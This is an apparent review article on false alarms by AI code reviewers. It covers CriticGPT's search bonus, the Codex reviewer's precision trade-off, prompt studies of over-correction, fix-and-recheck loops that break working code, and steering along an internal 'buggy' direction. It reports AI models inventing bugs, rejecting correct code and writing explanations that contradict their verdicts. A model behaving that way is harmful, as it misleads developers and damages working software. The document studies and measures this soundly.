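| Critique | Passages | Reward score | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 0.4 | Total, bonus 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `floor` should be `ceil` | 1 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| B: A, and `red` should be `blue` | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | **2.1** | 2.9 |
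| C: B, and the function name is vague | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| D: C, and `math.ceil` returns a decimal number | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | **3.4** |

With no bonus, the program picks A and misses a bug. With a bonus of 0.4, it picks B, which names only the two bugs. With 0.8, it picks D, which adds a nitpick and a claim that is false because `math.ceil` returns a whole number. The program accepts an extra passage if it lowers the reward score by less than the bonus.

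The researchers tried four bonus values, corresponding to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among the critiques sampled during the search. As the bonus rose, the critiques became more complete but contained more spurious claims. The CriticGPT results above use the third setting, with four passages on average. Without any search, CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims but could be less complete than ChatGPT on natural bugs.

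The setting can be changed without retraining the critic. The researchers do not say which value is best, because that depends on how much harm missed bugs and invented ones do. For CriticGPT, the harm would be the effect on the next ChatGPT model, and the researchers judged it too expensive to train a separate model for each setting.

### Whether the reward causes the false alarms

One explanation for false alarms is that training rewards models for finding faults. CriticGPT's training fits this explanation because most of the code it saw contained a bug that its raters knew about, so a critic that reported nothing would almost always have been wrong. The small detectors were under similar but weaker pressure, since half the code in their training sets was buggy.

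Disagreement among raters may have contributed to the invented bugs. Raters could reliably tell when a critique mentioned the inserted bug, but they often disagreed about nitpicks. A reward model trained on their ratings gets a clearer signal about whether a critique found the bug than about whether it complained needlessly.

CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, which had no such specialised training. OpenAI also trained a version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of data and computation. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall than this version. This is probably largely because OpenAI told raters to favour accurate, concise critiques, and the reward model learned from their scores.

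Training a model to criticise therefore does not in itself increase false alarms. The balance between real and invented bugs depends on how much the reward adds for a real bug and subtracts for an invented one. The search method supports this reading, since changing only the bonus made the same critic invent more or fewer problems. The researchers didn't train a critic on code with inserted bugs together with a large amount of correct code, so the experiments can't show how such a critic would behave.

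### People working with the critic

In another experiment, contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks, so the people mainly contributed by removing bad comments.

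The raters did not remove all of the invented bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a general-audience summary, acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard competitive programming problems. For each pair of solutions, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, the contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers suspect that a single critique was too little effort to find bugs in solutions that had taken many attempts to produce.

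### The reviewer OpenAI deployed

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, that comments on pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval). In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, which then finds no bugs.

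They express the choice as a formula for the value of one comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Rearranged, this says that a comment is worth posting only if its chance of being correct exceeds

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five in lost time and patience. If a real bug would waste two hours later, the reviewer should report it when the chance of being right is at least 12%. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. A typo correction that saves two minutes is not worth posting even when it is right. The best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms therefore differs from project to project, and OpenAI lets developers adjust it through written instructions, without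 retraining.

Trębacz and colleagues also explain why they don't use the same model to check code during training and to review it after deployment. While a code-writing model is being trained, automatic checkers should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive, and they can receive extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended, and each wrong guess wastes a person's time. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for finding faults produces false alarms, at least when the reward is designed for a setting where false alarms do little harm.

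Caution is only part of why the reviewer is precise. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Specialised training improved the results further. More computation per review also mostly reduced false alarms, although that test covered only issues that people had already confirmed.

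OpenAI kept the same priorities in 2026. According to its guide *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, Codex posts comments on GitHub, a code-sharing site, only about issues labeled P0 or P1, which mark high-priority risks. Projects can add their own review rules.

### How often developers acted on the comments

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments were followed by a code change, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to the comments were positive, but users who react may not be typical.

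In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) provide an independent comparison by counting how often someone marked an AI reviewer's comment as resolved in 341 public Python projects.

| Reviewer | Comments | Marked as resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88% |
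| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

Codex ranked last, even though OpenAI had prioritized precision. But Copilot commented much more often on documentation and style, where fixes are easy and seldom disputed. The three reviewers also worked on different pull requests.

Neither OpenAI's figure nor this one measures precision, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything, change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer, or leave a real bug for later. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments by the three reviewers. In 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment, in 67 the developer called it incorrect, and in 112 the developer replied that the code was deliberately written that way.

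In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the written account, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers hired for the evaluation found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Several times, Trębacz had thought a Codex comment on their own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's work that it was right.

Nobody has measured how many bugs go unreported because of the preference for precision. One outside result suggests low recall. Vaughan (2026), in *The Code Review Agent Benchmark*, reports that Codex with default settings passed 20.1% of the tests in a benchmark for code reviewers, and that four reviewers together passed 41.5%. Vaughan also reports that 84% of the reviewers' comments counted as useful in the benchmark, and attributes the low scores to the reviewers looking at different issues from those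 the tests cover. Codex's 20.1% score therefore reflects both bugs that it missed and issues that its designers told it to leave alone.

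## Prompts that ask for an explanation and a fix

OpenAI changed how readily its review models report bugs through training and a search setting, but most programmers can change only their prompt. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models and found that asking them to explain their verdict and correct any fault they found mostly made them reject more correct code. People often ask for this because they assume a more demanding prompt gets a more careful answer. Jin and Chen call the tendency to reject or change correct code over-correction. Their earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), reported a first version of the result with three models.

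### One set of programs, three requests

For the 2026 study, the researchers assembled a paired benchmark from three collections of short Python programs, each with a written task:

- HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems. The buggy versions come from Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OCTOPACK*. One of them changed each correct solution by hand so that it still runs but fails at least one test.
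- MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, supplies 533 pairs. Jin and Chen built the buggy versions by joining faulty fragments from another collection to the rest of the correct solution.
- QuixBugs supplies 40 algorithms, each with a known defect and its correction.

Jin and Chen count more than 700 tasks, but Farrag, who later repeated the study, found that the 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different tasks, which brings the total to 295. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs do not compile, mostly because of wrong indentation, which the prompts tell the models to ignore. In 28 of them, indentation is the only fault. A model that accepts one of these 28 programs follows its instructions but is marked as missing a bug.

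The five models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. All are now old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024.

Each model received the task description and one program, without any tests, and answered three prompts:

1. The verdict-only prompt asks whether the code meets the requirement and allows only yes or no.
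2. The second prompt also asks for a brief explanation of why the code does or does not meet the requirement.
3. The full prompt has three steps: a yes-or-no verdict, then an explanation if the answer was no, then corrected code if the answer was no.

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so a model that answers immediately chooses yes or no before it writes any explanation. The explanation can justify a hasty verdict but can't correct it. The longer request still influences the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before answering. Two of the three steps in the full prompt apply only if the answer is no, which may suggest to the model that a fault is likely.

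### Many more rejections, few more bugs

Jin and Chen treat correct code as the "positive" class, so their "false negative rate" is the share of correct programs that a model flags as buggy, and their "false positive rate" is the share of buggy programs that it accepts.

Each cell below gives the percentages for the three prompts in order: verdict only, with explanation, and with explanation and fix.

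| Model | False alarms, HumanEval | False alarms, MBPP | Bugs accepted, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 2.4 / 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 2.4 / 1.2 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 8.5 / 7.3 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 17.1 / 6.7 / 6.1 |
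| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 6.7 / 14.6 / 4.9 |

Every model rejected more correct code with the full prompt than with the verdict-only prompt, and GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs with the full prompt but also rejected 77 more correct ones (120 instead of 43). If one program in 100 were buggy, those rates would lower its precision from 3.6% to 1.4%.

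Farrag averaged the published rates over all five models and three collections. The false-alarm rate was 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt, about 51% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 60.7% with the full prompt, which asked for a fix as well. Each added request therefore accounted for about half of the increase. The share of bugs the models accepted as correct code fell only from 11.5% to 7.9%.

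Asking for an explanation without a fix did not make every model reject more code. On HumanEval, it led Mistral Small 3.1 to raise fewer false alarms but accept twice as many bugs.

Some of the differences are too small to trust. Jin and Chen published a second set of rates for the full prompt when they tested a remedy, and these differ from the first set by up to 12 points. In the second set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 46.0% of correct HumanEval programs, compared with 36.0% in the first, and Gemini rejected 25.0%, slightly below its verdict-only rate. The increase is therefore clear for GPT-4o but unproven for Gemini, and Claude's 3.8-point rise on MBPP could be noise.

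The 2025 study shows the same pattern. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct programs only. The full prompt raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 89.0%, a similar rise from a much higher starting point. It added 0 to 11 percentage points for the other two models, depending on the collection.

### Wrong variables and wrong functions

Muennighoff and colleagues sorted HumanEval's 164 inserted bugs into six types.

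| Type | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value misuse | 44 | A running product starts at 0 instead of 1 |
| Missing logic | 33 | A distance calculation leaves out `abs` |
| Excess logic | 31 | The code adds 1 to a finished result |
| Operator misuse | 25 | A check for a negative balance uses `== 0` |
| Variable misuse | 23 | An average divides by `mean` |
| Function misuse | 8 | The code calls `lower()` where another function belongs |

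The variable-misuse example should return the average distance of numbers from their mean. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the distances add up to 4, and dividing by the count gives 1.0. The buggy version divides by the mean, 2.5, and returns 1.6.

With the full prompt, GPT-4o rejected all 164 buggy programs, including the 23 variable misuses and eight function misuses. This is weak evidence of skill, because the model also rejected 73% of the correct programs. The misuse samples are also small. A model that missed 12% of variable misuses would still have about a one-in-20 chance of catching all 23, and one that missed 31% of function misuses would have about the same chance of catching all eight.

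Jin and Chen compare bug types only for explanations of buggy programs that the models correctly rejected. Their sample contains 34 explanations of function misuses across all models and collections, and they advise caution about that category.

Finding such a bug is also different from repairing it. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original GPT-4 the buggy code and its tests. It repaired 43.5% of the variable misuses and half of the function misuses, compared with 47.0% of all the bugs.

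### The reasons the models gave

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by their main reason. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The objections in the last column are invented examples about a corrected `boxes_needed` that rounds up for both colours.

| Reason | Share | What such an objection might be |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error: the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% | The function miscounts when pens are left over |
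| Added requirement: the code breaks a rule the task never states | 14.1% | The function must also return the number of empty spaces |
| Boundary error: the code is off by one or mishandles a limit | 13.2% | Twenty red pens in boxes of ten need two boxes, but the function returns three |
| Misread specification: the model misunderstands the task | 11.7% | Leftover pens of both colours should share a box |

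The last objection shows how a rejection works under the full prompt. The model answers no. Asked for a reason, it explains that the function wastes a box when both colours have pens left over. It then replaces the calculation:

```python
return math.ceil((red + blue) / per_box)
```

For 25 red and 25 blue pens in boxes of ten, the original function returns 6 and the replacement returns 5. The task asks for a separate set of boxes for each color, so 6 is right and the replacement introduces a bug. A programmer in a hurry could easily accept the change, because the explanation is specific and the new code is shorter.

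Logic error was the most common reason for flagging correct code in all five models. The category is loose because the models often claimed that the algorithm was wrong without giving an input on which it fails. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models were mostly making false claims about what the code does. OpenAI's raters, by contrast, found nitpicks in critiques of ChatGPT's code. The difference may be due to Jin and Chen's prompts, which asked only whether the code met the requirement.

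The classification covers the explanations that models wrote after giving a verdict, which may not describe what caused the verdict. A model may be inclined to reject the code for another reason, such as training that rewards finding faults, and then write the most plausible objection it can.

Jin and Chen suggest asking the model to cite the exact part of the task that the code violates and to give an input that produces a wrong output. The made-up boundary objection would fail that test, since `math.ceil(20 / 10)` is 2.

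### Explanations that contradict the verdict or name the wrong bug

Jin and Chen also checked whether the explanations supported the verdicts. GPT-4o graded each one as consistent, contradictory or unclear, including its own.

Outright contradictions were uncommon. Each model reviewed more than 1,400 programs under each of the two prompts that asked for explanations. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 answers (about 2%), and Mistral Small 3.1 in 158 (about 5%).

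In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected the program and then described code that met the task, as one would expect if the model commits to rejecting the program and then finds nothing wrong, whereas in 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it accepted the program and then described a defect. In these cases, a tool that reads only the verdict would record a false alarm for GPT-4o and may miss a bug that Gemini had described.

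When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, the graders compared its explanation with the known bug. The explanations described the failure correctly in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and collection. They matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases.

The lower figures exaggerate the problem. In one example, a function that counts digits runs its loop until a number equals 12, when it should stop at 0. The model's explanation identified this condition and described the consequence, but called the bug missing logic. The benchmark labels it value misuse, so the explanation counted as a mismatch, even though a programmer could have used it to fix the bug.

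Farrag asked a more practical question, whether the explanation identified the changed code. Other models judged 3,643 explanations from six newer models and found that 99.5% did. The judges passed checks that used explanations written to blame the wrong line, but Farrag did not compare their judgements with human judgements.

### Whether some rejections were reasonable

Both of Jin and Chen's studies assume that the reference programs are correct and the task descriptions are clear. If a description is vague, a model may interpret the task differently from the benchmark and reject a program for that reason, and its interpretation may be equally valid.

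Task descriptions in programming benchmarks are often short or incomplete. *MHPP* (2024), a study of these benchmarks, reports that MBPP's descriptions average about 16 words per sentence. It traces 10.6% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to unclear descriptions and another 8.2% to missing constraints or incorrect tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added explicit input conditions, such as that a number must be positive, to 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and found mistakes in more than 10% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

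One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 5, the answer is 5, but the task's example gives 4, although 4! = 24 is not divisible by 5. The reference program likewise returns 6 for an input of 7, although 6! = 720 is not divisible by 7, and it still passed the benchmark's tests. Each MBPP reference program appears in about six pairs on average, so a model that correctly rejects one faulty program can be scored as raising several false alarms.

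Faulty reference programs cannot explain GPT-4o's results, though. When Farrag ran stricter tests, 17 of the 164 HumanEval solutions failed. Even if GPT-4o rejected all 17 for good reasons under both prompts, its false-alarm rate without them would still be 18% with the verdict-only prompt and 70% with the full prompt.

Vague descriptions cannot fully explain the increase either, because all three prompts used the same descriptions. But a more demanding prompt could make a model read a vague description more strictly. Jin and Chen acknowledge that asking for explanations and fixes may signal different review criteria, so part of the increase may reflect a changed standard rather than worse reasoning.

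### The same prompts with newer models

Farrag tested six models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same prompts and programs, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. With Jin and Chen's scoring, these models rejected 14.9% of the programs labelled correct under the verdict-only prompt and 20.3% under the full prompt. Both rates are about a third of those in the original study, but the proportional increase between the two prompts was similar. The models, the sampling settings and the access method all changed between the studies, so it is unclear which change lowered the rates.

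Correcting the labels lowered the rates further.

| Labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix | Increase, comparing the same programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After removing programs that failed stricter tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| After also checking disputed programs against their descriptions | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |

More than half of the remaining increase disappeared when Farrag looked for real defects in the rejected programs. Under the full prompt, 135 of the "correct" programs had been rejected by at least one model. Farrag found defects in 77 of them, judged 29 to be ambiguous and found no defect in 23. The other six kept an earlier classification. Many of the defects were obscure, such as Java numbers growing too large for their type, and some teams would not care about them.

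The alternative reading is largely right for these newer models, since most of the rejected programs were defective or open to interpretation. But the search concentrated on rejected programs, so programs that every model accepted may contain undiscovered defects, which would make the corrected rates slightly too low.

The effect of the prompt also depends on the model. The full prompt raised the false-alarm rate by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by only 1.9 points for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Luna's rate rose by 2.6 points, but the model already rejected 24.8% of correct programs under the verdict-only prompt, far more than the other five models.

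The full prompt raises more false alarms, but it also supplies working fixes. When the six models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their proposed fixes passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two most thorough test sets. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the full prompt adds about two false alarms and supplies nine working fixes. A programmer would probably accept that trade, but the fixes don't help an automatic check that uses only the verdict.

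### Two prompts that put the verdict last

In 2025, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that drop the request for a fix and separate understanding the task from judging the code.

The first, called the Two-Phase Reflective Prompt, asks the model to list everything the task requires, then mark each item as satisfied or not satisfied before giving a verdict. For `boxes_needed`, the list might contain "use separate boxes for each colour" and "return the total number of boxes". Writing this list makes the model less likely to assume that the colours must share a box.

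The second, the Behavioral Comparison Prompt, asks the model to describe what the program should do and what the code actually does. The model then compares the two descriptions point by point.

The table gives false-alarm rates in percent for the verdict-only prompt, the list of requirements and the comparison, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 / 28.0 / 14.6 | 36.3 / 51.7 / 31.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 / 10.0 |
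| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 / 32.3 / 26.2 | 33.5 / 30.9 / 37.5 | 27.5 / 17.5 / 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 / 17.1 / 22.0 | 43.1 / 33.9 / 37.3 | 20.0 / 22.5 / 17.5 |

Each prompt lowered the rate in seven of the nine comparisons. GPT-4o improved the most, although the list of requirements raised its rate on MBPP by 15 points. This may be because a one-line task gives the model little to list, so it adds requirements of its own.

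The experiment used only correct programs, so it did not measure how many bugs the two prompts would let through. A prompt that led the models to accept every program would have achieved a perfect score.

Mahmud provides part of the missing evidence, from a test on computer chip code that included buggy programs. Asking weaker models to reason before giving a verdict sharply reduced their false alarms. A controlled comparison showed that where the reasoning appeared in the answer mattered more than the instruction to reason. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict did not help. These results fit the behaviour of GPT-4o, which sometimes rejected a program and then wrote an explanation that supported accepting it.

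### Running the proposed fix

The 2026 study keeps the full prompt and adds a check afterwards, which Jin and Chen call the Fix-guided Verification Filter. When a model rejects a program, it also supplies corrected code, and the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the task description.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
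| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the program, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the program, because the fix made it worse |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Ask the model again, up to twice, then keep the rejection if the case is still unresolved |

The proposed fix that lets red and blue pens share a box fails a test with 25 pens of each colour, where the correct answer is six boxes. The original passes, so the filter accepts it. If the only test instead uses 25 red and 20 blue pens, both versions return the correct answer of five and pass. The extra inputs show that the two versions sometimes differ, but the filter has no expected answer to settle which is right, so it keeps the rejection of the original.

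Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced false alarms by more than half.

| Collection | False alarms before | False alarms after | Bugs accepted before | Bugs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The small increase in accepted bugs comes from buggy programs that pass the available tests. It was largest on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

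These results overstate how useful the filter is for reviewing new code. The benchmark's tests already separate most correct programs from buggy ones without a model, but a programmer reviewing new code often has no tests for the behaviour it adds. Farrag also found that the MBPP tests never ran because the code defined the checks but did not call them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The published improvement on MBPP therefore depends on the generated inputs.

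Farrag reran the filter on newer models' rejections, this time calling the tests. The filter reversed 62 of 195 false alarms, lowering the false alarm rate on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, but the share of bugs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. It did just as well using only the examples in the task description, so it does not need hidden tests.

Many of the apparent false alarms that the filter left in place pointed to real bugs. In 82 cases, the filter kept the rejection because the original and the fix gave different outputs on a generated input. Farrag checked these inputs against the task descriptions. The descriptions allowed the input in 64 cases, and among those they supported the fix's output in 57 and the original's in two.

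A reviewer that can run code may still not test its own objection. Farrag also gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent with permission to run Python. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18.2%. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. Those runs showed whether the correction worked, but not whether the original program had a fault.

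Showing the six models how the program performed on the examples in the task description also helped little. It lowered false alarms by 1.5 points, and with the fully corrected labels the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Programmers who apply a proposed fix without running it can damage working code. Farrag tested 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct after all the label checks. Thirty-five of the fixes, or 28.9%, failed the tests or did not run.

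## Repeated bug fixing and the model's internal signal for buggy code

In Farrag's tests, about three in ten needless fixes broke a working program. Many bug-fixing tools apply the model's change, ask it to look for bugs in the new version, and repeat until it finds none, so each false alarm is another chance to break the program. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, followed correct and incorrect programs through such a loop. They also examined the internals of one of the models to find what makes it report a bug.

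### A loop without tests or memory

The programs are C++ solutions submitted to programming competitions. The researchers picked 20 problems at random and 40 submissions for each. A typical submission has about 40 lines. A submission counts as correct if it passes all the hidden tests for its problem (23 on average) within the time limit.

In each turn, the model sees only the current program and a note that the program may or may not contain bugs. It gets no problem statement, test results or record of earlier changes. This can happen when a user approves changes without reading them, or when one model hands its work to another.

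The researchers compared two ways of making changes. With single edits, the model writes a few sentences about the program and names the most important bug, if any. It also gives the lines to replace and the new lines, which a script inserts. With whole-file edits, the model writes out the entire corrected program.

The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both small and well behind current models. In the main runs, each model chose its most probable next token at every step, so it always gave the same answer to the same program.

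### How often the loop repairs and breaks code

Two rates describe what happens in a turn:

- **The repair rate** is the share of incorrect programs that a turn makes correct.
- **The damage rate** is the share of correct programs that a turn makes incorrect.

Wang-Lin and colleagues calculated both rates over all turns of a run, so even a run that starts from correct code has a repair rate. There, it measures how often the model fixed code it had broken earlier.

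| Model and type of edit | Damage, correct start | Repair, correct start | Damage, incorrect start | Repair, incorrect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.261 | 0.023 |
| Gemini, whole file | 0.165 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.101 |
| Qwen, single edits | 0.424 | 0.041 | 0.440 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, whole file | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

When Qwen started from a correct program and made single edits, it broke a working program in 42% of turns and fixed a broken one in 4%. Whole-file edits broke working programs less often. When Gemini rewrote whole files that had started out incorrect, it fixed programs more often than it broke them, an exception to the paper's general claim that models break programs more often than they fix them.

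A turn improves a collection of programs only if it repairs more of them than it breaks. That requires the share of buggy programs to exceed

damage rate / (damage rate + repair rate).

Calculated from the damage rate for correct submissions and the repair rate for incorrect ones, this threshold is about 93% for Gemini and 99% for Qwen with single edits, and 62% and 84% with whole-file edits. These figures are rough because the published rates are averages over whole runs, and the rates for the first turn may differ. Still, hardly any real code is buggy enough for this loop to help.

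Both rates fell when the models could also choose less probable tokens and had up to 100 turns. Gemini's damage rate from a correct start was then 0.216 with single edits and 0.015 with whole-file edits. One likely reason is that these runs contain many late turns in which the program no longer changes.

The damage rate understates the number of false alarms, at least with single edits, because a needless change can leave a program working. In the runs that started from correct submissions, Gemini must have raised a false alarm in at least 29% of its turns on working code, and Qwen in at least 42%. Faulty labels matter less here than in most of the earlier studies, because an edit that makes a submission fail tests it used to pass has almost certainly made it worse, even if the submission already had hidden defects.

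Some of the damage probably occurs because the model isn't given the problem statement. A model that sees only 40 lines of competition code has to guess what they are for, and it may "correct" them to solve a slightly different problem. The rates therefore apply to fixing code without the problem statement, and would probably be lower for a model that knew the task.

### Changes made and undone

In the main runs, the models always gave the same answer to the same program, so once an earlier version reappeared, the run would have repeated the same changes forever. The researchers stopped each run at that point and recorded how it had ended.

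In one of Gemini's runs, the disputed line multiplies a running total by the length of a domain name, which extends from position `k` to position `l`:

```cpp
q *= l - k + 1;   // original
q *= l - k;       // after one turn
q *= l - k + 1;   // after two turns
```

In the first turn, Gemini criticised the expression `l - k`, although the program contained `l - k + 1`. It concluded that the length should be `l - k + 1`, and then removed the `+ 1`. In the second turn, it criticised `l - k + 1`, which was no longer there, and restored it. Both explanations sound specific, but in each one Gemini criticised the version it was about to insert.

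Single edits led to cycles much more often than whole-file edits, and the cycles were longer. In some cycles, the program alternated between correct and incorrect versions, so whether a user got working or broken code depended on when the tool stopped. To test whether the written explanation caused the cycling, the researchers also had Gemini explain its reasoning before rewriting the whole file. They concluded that the single edits were responsible.

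A run can also stop changing the program while the model still reports a bug. Gemini once reported a misplaced `break` statement and then replaced the lines with identical ones. In other runs, the model tried to edit lines that did not exist, or repeated itself until its answer was useless. A tool that stops when the code stops changing would count all these runs as successes.

### An internal direction for "buggy"

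As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers, meaning a particular combination of increases and decreases, that goes with some property of the text. Wang-Lin and colleagues did this for Qwen in five steps:

1. Ask the model whether a program contains a bug, and allow only "Y" or "N" as an answer.
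2. Keep the programs for which one of the two answers has a probability above 90%.
3. Record the activations at the last token of the prompt.
4. Average them over the programs the model calls buggy, and subtract the average over those it calls clean. The difference is the direction.
5. Add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model works on a task, or subtract it. This is called steering.

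For example, if each token had only two numbers, and the average were (3, 1) for programs called buggy and (1, 2) for programs called clean, the direction would be (2, −1). Subtracting half of it from a program at (2, 2) would give (1, 2.5), which is close to the clean average.

The researchers scored each program by how far its activations pointed along the direction. From about layer 19, the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly. Two tests ruled out the possibility that the direction only encoded the letter "Y", which was a concern because the last layers prepare the answer. First, in layers 19 to 22, the direction was no more similar to the difference between the output weights for "Y" and "N" than a random direction would be. Second, steering with it also changed the model's answers in a different task, counting the problems in a program, including formatting and readability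 problems.

They then steered the bug-fixing loop. Subtracting half the direction stopped all edits, so every correct program stayed correct and the model repaired none of the incorrect ones. Adding half the direction lengthened the runs only slightly, because the model began to propose changes to lines that were not in the program, which ended the loop.

Steering changed Qwen's answers about two tiny programs. The unsteered model found nothing wrong with a program that prints "Hello, World!", but with the direction added, it wrote that the program "is correct and contains a bug" and blamed a deprecated namespace. The unsteered model noticed the typo in a program that prints "Hello, Word!", but with the direction subtracted, it described the string as correct.

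### Verdicts and correctness

Wang-Lin and colleagues conclude that models have an internal representation of buggy code and that its false activation leads them to fix bugs that do not exist. The steering results support part of this conclusion, because changing the activations along the direction changed whether Qwen reported a bug.

But the researchers built the direction from Qwen's own verdicts, not from test results, so the programs labeled buggy include its false alarms and those labeled clean include bugs it missed. The direction may therefore represent a general tendency to find fault, which would explain why it also affected the count of formatting problems.

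Subtracting such a direction has the same effect as raising the threshold for reporting a bug. OpenAI's bonus for each criticised passage also traded missed bugs against invented ones, but in small steps, whereas the subtraction in this experiment stopped the model from reporting bugs altogether. A signal could reduce false alarms without losing real bugs only if it differed between false reports and correct ones. Comparing the scores of correct and incorrect programs among those that Qwen flagged would have tested this, but the researchers do not report doing so. They also looked for the direction in only one model.

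Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, derived a direction by comparing a model's activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task, as judged by tests. In four models, this direction identified correct programs better than the model's stated confidence or the probability it gave to the code. This suggests that models hold some information about correctness that their verdicts don't reflect.

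That information is hard to extract reliably. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) built the direction in many ways for the same four models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. One is a coding version of the Qwen model that Wang-Lin and colleagues steered. The main test was picking the correct program from four candidates, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The researchers used HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that call external libraries.

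Subtracting averages, as Wang-Lin and colleagues did, worked better than the main alternative on both benchmarks, but no other choice was consistently best. On BigCodeBench, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71% to 77% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 54% for using only the last token. On HumanEval, using only the last token worked better.

The researchers also expected a cleaner direction from pairs of programs that differ only in the bug. They built these pairs by making small changes to correct solutions, such as replacing one variable with another, and keeping the changed programs that failed the tests.

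| Direction built from | Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions and separately written failed attempts | Pick the correct one of four candidates | 56.7% | 52.8% |
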